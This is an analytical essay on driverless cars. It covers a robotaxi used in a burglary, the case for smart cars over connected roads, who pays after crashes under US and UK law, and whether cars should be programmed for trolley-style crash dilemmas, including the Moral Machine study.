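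In January 2026 a burglar used a Waymo as a getaway car. He rode it to a San Francisco yoga studio, took a large amount of clothing, and was back in the car within three minutes. According to Fikar's *Robotaxi pomáhá zlodějům*, he probably booked the ride with a prepaid card, and the police had not found him by June. Lipson and Kurman feared that driverless cars might become "ubiquitous robotic spies" that pass information to the police. But here, Waymo had deleted the cabin recording by the time of an April warrant, and faces and number plates were blurred in the recordings from the car's 29 outside cameras.

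### Smart cars or smart roads?

Chapter 7 of "Driverless" is titled "Build Smart Cars, Not Smart Highways". In Columbia Magazine, Lipson gave cost as the main reason. Since the 1930s, General Motors had promoted roads that communicate with cars, but fitting the technology into the road cost too much per mile. A car with its own intelligence can use existing lane markings and traffic lights.

In his review, Parkin thought Lipson and Kurman had dismissed connected roads too quickly. They did not explore the technical problems of linking cars to each other and to the road, such as communication delays and cyber security. He also found them somewhat inconsistent because they liked the idea of messages guiding cars away from congestion but seemed to regard city control as interference.

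Both problems Parkin names help Lipson and Kurman's case. A car can't safely wait for a message before it brakes, and checking that the message is genuine takes more time. In the University of Michigan's *Building hack-resistant driverless cars* (2021), Di Ma, a security researcher at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, describes time as the fundamental difficulty. Connected roads also give attackers another target. In one scenario in RAND's *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles*, hackers take control of the infrastructure that manages traffic lights.

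Even so, a car that carries its own intelligence can still be hacked. Lipson and Kurman's smart car also needs a network, because fleet learning requires the cars to send back what they record and receive new software. And a connected road could ease Waymo's trouble with freeway closures by announcing a closure before the car reaches the ramp. As long as the car can still read the signs itself, a late or false message would at worst cause a detour.

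### Who pays?

Lipson told Columbia Magazine that regulation and insurance raised "quantifiable safety and liability issues", not technological problems. He was right about the amounts, since an insurer that knows how often a fleet crashes and what the injuries cost can calculate a premium, but it can't determine by calculation who ought to pay it.

Road law has traditionally assumed that a driver controls the car. Savirimuthu points out that the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to "at all times be able to control his vehicle", and British law made the same assumption. Since 2022, an amendment to the convention has let an approved automated system meet the requirement for a driver. After an ordinary crash, the injured person shows that a driver was careless, and that driver's insurer pays. If software was driving, the injured person has to seek compensation from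 the company that made the car, wrote the software or ran the taxi service. Halpern also lists the city, if it failed to maintain the road.

Three companies are about to divide these roles in the San Francisco Bay Area. Lucid makes the cars, Nuro supplies the software and Uber plans to offer the rides. Gil (2026) reports in *Uber’s Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area* that they began testing without safety drivers in November 2026 and expect to open to the public early in 2027. If one of these taxis ran a red light and hit someone, each company could try to blame another.

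The victim might then have to prove that the car or its software was defective, which can mean paying experts to examine a program that its owner wants to keep secret. If a human had been driving, the same crash would be a simple case of negligence. Koopman thinks product liability should be a last resort here. He proposes that the law give a "computer driver" the same duty of care as a human one and hold the manufacturer responsible for any breach. A court would then ask only whether a careful person would have stopped at the light. It would still need to decide which of several companies counts as the manufacturer.

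Lipson and Kurman also wanted federal liability standards for software, sensors and the body of the car, so that insurers could understand their risks and makers could avoid malicious lawsuits. After a crash, insurers and the police would inspect a "black box" to find out what the software had decided. Lipson and Kurman suggested that insurers might sell cover to taxi companies ride by ride.

More controversially, Lipson and Kurman imagine a driverless taxi with "a 200-page click-through license" in which the passenger gives up the right to sue. The Millions' review, *The Future Is … Soon* (2018), called the tone "oddly rosy" and said the scene sounded like "a dystopian Disney ride for lawyers". The practical objections are stronger. Koopman warned Congress that when companies force injured people into private arbitration, each injury costs the maker less and the public may never hear of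 the defect. A waiver would have much the same effect. It also could not bind pedestrians or others outside the car, who never agreed to it, so the question of who pays for their injuries would remain.

Britain has gone further towards deciding in advance who pays. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, already in force as Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) notes, makes the insurer of a car that was driving itself compensate the victim first. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the car drives. The law firm Lewis Silkin asks in *Green light for self driving cars* whether consumers will ultimately bear the cost.

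Much of the 2024 Act still depends on detailed regulations. Operators have been able to apply for permits for driverless taxi and bus services since May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), and from January 2027 companies may not advertise a car as "driverless" unless the authorities have approved it as one. The government's draft safety principles require a car to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. This standard is higher than the average driver, the benchmark Lipson later accepted, and harder to measure than miles between collisions.

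Rules on hacking are less advanced in both countries. The British government asked for evidence on cyber security but had not published its response by late July. A Connected Vehicle Security Act was moving through the US Congress in August, according to McMullan (2026) in *An Upcoming Novel Imagines a World*.

Koopman told Congress in 2023 that federal vehicle standards did not cover the safety of computer drivers, which left much of the oversight to recalls and the states. California's freeway ban shows that a state can act before anyone is hurt. But the ban doesn't determine who compensates people injured by driverless taxis on other roads. Someone hit by one of Uber's next year may have to sue all three companies to find out which one owes the money.

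## Should a driverless car be programmed to choose whom to hit?

A driverless car should not be programmed to choose whom to hit by comparing the people involved. It needs rules for crashes it can't avoid, but engineers can base them on braking, keeping to the lane and keeping bystanders out of the crash. Lipson was right that nobody should hold back a safer car until philosophers agree about such cases, though there is little sign that anyone has done so. The more important choices come up in ordinary driving, where small decisions about speed and distance determine who bears the risk.

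### The trolley problem and its car version

In 1967 the British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram about to kill five people on the track. The driver can steer onto another track, where one person will die instead. In later versions a bystander makes the choice by pulling a switch. Most people would divert the tram. Far fewer would push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop it, and almost nobody thinks a surgeon may kill a healthy patient to supply organs for five sick ones, although all three acts would kill one person to save five.

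For philosophers, the trolley problem is the puzzle of explaining why people judge these cases so differently. In the roundtable *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), law professor William Widen complains that many articles on the subject miss this and treat a thought experiment as a practical question.

In the car version, a driverless car is about to hit five people and can avoid them only by turning into a side road, where it will hit one. Other versions set passengers against pedestrians, or children against the old. All of them are crash dilemmas, in which the car can't avoid harm and its software affects who suffers it. The car version also requires an instruction that an engineer could program in advance, which Foot's version did not.

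### Crash dilemmas in the book

Lipson and Kurman list seven misconceptions that hold driverless cars back, and the fifth is that the cars create moral dilemmas. In extracts from the Chinese edition on Goodreads, they argue that the cars face the same moral choices as human drivers. They think people are uncomfortable because the software will sometimes have to put numbers on the lives of people and animals and compare them. They reply that drivers already judge by instinct who can be sacrificed, and that insurers already put a price on injuries to each part of the body.

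The point about drivers is weak. A driver with half a second to react brakes or swerves, probably without weighing anything, while an engineer writes a crash rule months earlier. Planetizen's *Macabre Ethical Dilemmas* gives this difference as the reason automated cars attract special scrutiny. The philosopher Patrick Lin, whose defence of trolley cases Roff (2018) discusses in *The folly of trolleys*, concludes that programmers bear more responsibility for bad outcomes because they have time to get the decision right.

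Elsewhere in the book, Lipson and Kurman treat the subject as a real problem. They write that someone at every talk asks whether the car would hit two babies at the roadside or sacrifice the five adults inside. They answer that a democratic society should agree on public ethical rules for emergencies. The car's black box might then show that a company had given people outside the car a value of zero, or that a careless programmer had set the car to minimise damage to itself and ignore everything else.

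Halpern asked in The New York Review of Books whether the public would settle the rules in a referendum, or whether engineers or company executives would decide.

### Lipson's "silly debates"

Lipson was more dismissive in Columbia Magazine, where he contrasted "silly debates about the ethical dilemmas of driverless cars" with the number of people who die on the roads every week. The remark is Lipson's alone, and it is hard to reconcile with the book he wrote with Kurman, since a society can hardly agree on crash rules without debating them.

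With the unstated steps filled in, his argument is:

1. Crash dilemmas are rare.
2. Ordinary crashes, which driverless cars could prevent, are very common.
3. Time spent on dilemmas delays the cars that would prevent ordinary crashes.
4. So the debate about dilemmas should not hold up driverless cars.

The first premise is probably true, although Planetizen notes that there are few statistics on fatal dilemmas. Waymo's record gives a rough upper limit of one dilemma every 90 million miles, even if all of its roughly three serious crashes are counted as dilemmas.

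But rarity doesn't make the question meaningless, because a choice that is rare for one car can still come up often across a country. At the same rate, cars covering the 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year would have more than 30,000 serious crashes. If one in a hundred involved a real choice between victims, there would be over 300 such choices a year, and cars running the same program would follow the same rule in all of them.

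Lipson's conclusion still holds. Suppose that driverless cars halve road deaths, that one in a hundred of the remaining deaths happens in a dilemma, and that a badly chosen rule doubles the deaths in those cases. Deaths would then fall by 49.5 percent instead of 50 percent. A government that kept the cars off the road until it found the perfect rule would forgo that 49.5 percent reduction while it waited, in order to gain another half a percentage point.

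Only the third premise needs evidence, and there isn't much. The debate certainly took up attention. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley*, recalls that journalists, regulators and academics most often asked him whom the car should kill. For a short time, a working group he belonged to listed the trolley problem among the most significant barriers to fully automated cars. Templeton warned in *Yikes*, a blog post prompted by Barack Obama's interest in the subject, that waiting for an answer could delay the cars.

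American regulators didn't require companies to settle this question before putting driverless cars on the road. Their 15-point safety checklist, issued in 2016, included an item on no-win situations, according to WHYY's *Would you buy a car that might be programmed to kill you?*, but they asked car makers only to be open about how their cars would respond. Waymo opened its driverless service in 2020 with the philosophical question still unsettled. California's later freeway ban was unrelated to crash dilemmas.

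### What people want from the car

Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found another way dilemmas might delay driverless cars. Their 2016 paper in Science, *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (annotated for students in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*), reports six online surveys with 1,928 participants in total. In the first survey, 76 percent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23 percent approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

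The participants wanted other people's cars to minimise deaths but their own to protect whoever was inside, and they disliked the idea of a law requiring cars to minimise deaths. Their median stated likelihood of buying a driverless car was 21 percent under such a law and 59 percent if the government did not regulate the programming.

Bonnefon and his colleagues concluded that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevented, by putting people off a safer technology. That is close to Lipson's argument about delay, but it also makes the debate worth having, because if the wrong crash rule would scare buyers away, somebody ought to find out which rules would do that.

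These answers were to hypothetical questions about a product nobody could buy, and Bonnefon and his colleagues warned that opinion might change. In a May 2016 survey that Halpern cites, 55 percent said they would not ride in an autonomous vehicle at all. Driverless cars then arrived mostly as taxis, which passengers don't have to buy. According to Stanford Magazine's *The Dangers of (Self-)Driving Cars* (2018), participants in the Science surveys also said they wouldn't *ride* in a car that might sacrifice them. But Waymo's growth suggests that few passengers ask about this before riding.

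The same research group then collected opinions on a much larger scale through its Moral Machine website, where visitors saw cartoons of a car with failed brakes and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. The potential victims included executives, doctors, athletes, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a baby, a dog and a cat. Edmond Awad, one of the researchers, told journalists at a Knight Science Journalism seminar that four million people had visited the site and three million had completed the task. The final paper, published in Nature in 2018, covered nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

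Worldwide, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Nyholm (2023) reports in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that countries differed in how strongly people favoured the young and how much they thought breaking traffic laws should count against a pedestrian.

The large sample doesn't make up for the study's main weaknesses. The participants were volunteers who had found a website, and the game told them exactly who would die on each path, which no driver knows. The game also measured preferences that few people would defend as policy. Teresa Carr, a journalist at the seminar, asked what would stop the researchers from adding race if they already included gender and social status. Awad replied that the team had taken its categories from earlier psychological studies, which didn't answer her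 question about where to draw the line.

Awad and his colleagues reasonably defend their study by arguing that a crash rule does no good if the public rejects it and refuses to use the cars. The philosopher John Harris objects, in Nyholm's summary, that societies should settle matters of life and death through careful legal and moral deliberation rather than gut reactions to cartoons. The two positions are compatible, because a government can learn from a poll that people won't tolerate a rule, but a poll can't make the rule fair. Awad described the study as the start of a discussion.

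### Why a real crash differs from a trolley case

Unlike Foot's tram driver, who knows what will happen on each track, a car's software can only estimate outcomes. Smith points out that it can't determine how many people are in the next vehicle, what another driver is about to do, or how badly a given impact will hurt someone. Koopman adds that favouring certain people would invite cheating. If cars protected hospital staff and recognised them by their scrubs, other pedestrians would start wearing scrubs.

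In the same 2021 roundtable, Widen described a system he had seen at Georgia Tech that identified pedestrians in a basic way and let its operator assign each one any level of risk. Koopman thought a reliable version was still far off. This practical objection weakens every year as perception improves, but the objection that a machine should not rank people by age or profession doesn't depend on how accurate its perception is.

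The two cases also differ in timing, because the tram driver makes one choice after the brakes have failed, whereas a car makes many small ones before anything goes wrong. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, compares this with teaching learner drivers to slow down in advance on narrow streets, where a sudden obstacle might be impossible to avoid. He argues that skilled driving means recognising the "upstream decision points" where a driver can keep a dilemma from arising.

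Roff, who has studied the ethics of autonomous systems at the Brookings Institution, makes the point mathematically. She expects driverless cars to plan with a method called a partially observed Markov decision process. The software never knows the true state of the road, so it keeps a probability for each possibility, for example that a cyclist will turn or go straight on. Engineers attach a reward or a cost to each outcome. The software then looks for the policy, meaning a rule that picks an action for any set of probabilities, with the highest expected total reward:

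E[*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …]

Here *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward at the next step, and *γ* a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. As new sensor readings arrive, the software updates its probabilities and acts again.

Roff concludes from this that a system that learns by trial and error would have to rehearse a dilemma hundreds or thousands of times. Engineers would have to specify the right answer beforehand, so they couldn't use the mathematics to discover it. Roff also concludes that engineers make the important moral decisions when they choose the rewards and penalties for all driving.

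Her second conclusion is more convincing than her suggestion that trolley cases are simply a distraction. Uncertainty makes a crash rule harder to apply, but whoever sets those costs still has to decide whether a 30 percent chance of hitting one person is better or worse than a 20 percent chance of hitting two.

Philosophers disagree about whether the comparison with trolleys is worth making. Nyholm separates three disputes: whether the comparison trivialises real deaths, whether real crashes are too different for it to help, and whether the philosophical literature on trolleys was ever about the questions that matter for cars. He thinks the comparison is useful either way, because working out where it fails helps show what matters. Few philosophers now consider it a perfect analogy, according to the description of a later essay collection, *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics*. In an earlier review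 of Lipson and Kurman's book, Savirimuthu called the trolley problem "overburdened" and told readers there was more to driverless cars.

### Passing a cyclist

When a driverless car passes a cyclist on a two-way road, the more room it gives the cyclist, the closer it moves to oncoming traffic. The figures below are invented to illustrate this choice. They are in deaths per billion such passes.

| Gap left to the cyclist | Cyclists killed | People in cars killed | Total |
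|---|---|---|---|
| 3 feet | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| 4 feet | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| 5 feet | 10 | 24 | 34 |

If every death counts equally, the best gap is 4 feet. If the engineers count a cyclist's death double, perhaps because the cyclist didn't create the danger, it becomes 5 feet. If they count deaths in cars four times as heavily, perhaps because passengers are the customers, it becomes 3 feet. With a 3-foot gap, 20 more cyclists die than with a 4-foot gap, and six fewer people in cars die.

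Over many passes, the weights in the car's programming divide deaths between two groups of people as surely as the switch in Philippa Foot's trolley problem. On any single pass, though, almost certainly nobody is hurt, and the car never selects a victim. A passenger wouldn't notice a difference of a foot in the car's position.

The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the other lane is clear. Suppose this takes ten seconds and removes both risks. Over a billion passes, with one passenger in each car, the waiting would total about 317 years and save the 28 people who would have died at a gap of 4 feet. That is roughly 11 years of waiting for each life saved, which is well worth it on these figures. But a company that sells quick journeys might disagree, and the drivers stuck behind might try something dangerous.

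Nyholm recalls that Frances Kamm, a philosopher known for her work on the trolley problem, described a similar choice in 1996. She imagined a self-driving ambulance whose designers must decide in advance whether it should always rush dying patients to hospital, even if that means hitting pedestrians. As with the gap left beside a cyclist, the designers set the policy before knowing who will benefit and who will be hurt.

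Engineers can supply the numbers in the table but not the weights. Parkin had a good point in wanting Lipson and Kurman to draw on philosophy and sociology. Philosophers can ask whether cyclists should bear a danger that cars create, and sociologists can study how impatient drivers behave behind a cautious car.

### Rules that don't rank people

According to Koopman, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving favoured defensive driving in its 2017 report, condemned any classification of people by personal features such as age or gender, and ruled out sacrificing people who were not involved in the danger. It accepted that makers might program cars to reduce the number of injuries in general. On this view, most of the Moral Machine's questions should never figure in a car's decisions.

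Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who worked on the problem with Ford, derives similar rules from the duties human drivers already have. He says in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that a car should obey traffic law except where breaking it is necessary to avoid a collision, and should always maintain its duty of care to other road users. If a bicycle suddenly enters its lane and nobody is coming the other way, the car may cross the double yellow line. If someone is coming, it must stay on its own side and do everything physically possible to avoid the cyclist.

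The idea is to resolve the conflict with the person who caused it, without involving anyone else. Gerdes rejects calculations about whose death would do less harm, partly because a car couldn't make them reliably in the time available. He also expects that a maker whose car killed one person to save five would face serious liability. Templeton likewise doubts that any company would program a car to leave its right of way and hit someone on a pavement, however many lives that saved, or spend much effort teaching it to drive on pavements.

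Some manufacturers say they program only for safety, not for trolley problems. Gerdes thinks this is fair but incomplete, because the car will do something when a collision is unavoidable, whether or not anyone planned it. As a practical minimum, Smith suggests giving the car a few weighted general rules, such as slowing down, avoiding people, avoiding obstacles and staying in the lane, and accepting that they will sometimes produce a bad result.

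Gerdes's approach can draw on much of the public agreement that Lipson and Kurman wanted, because courts and legislators have spent a century working out what drivers owe one another. It works less well when nobody is at fault, as when a tree falls across the road. It could also be too strict. Suppose a child runs in front of the car, and swerving would certainly save the child but carry a 5 percent chance of scraping a vehicle in the next lane. A rule against involving anyone else would forbid the swerve, though most drivers would surely make it and few people would blame them.

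A duty of *reasonable* care could allow the swerve. But engineers would then have to decide how much risk to a bystander is reasonable and write that number into the software. Lipson and Kurman's demand that crash rules be public should also cover that number and the weights that determine how closely the car passes a cyclist.
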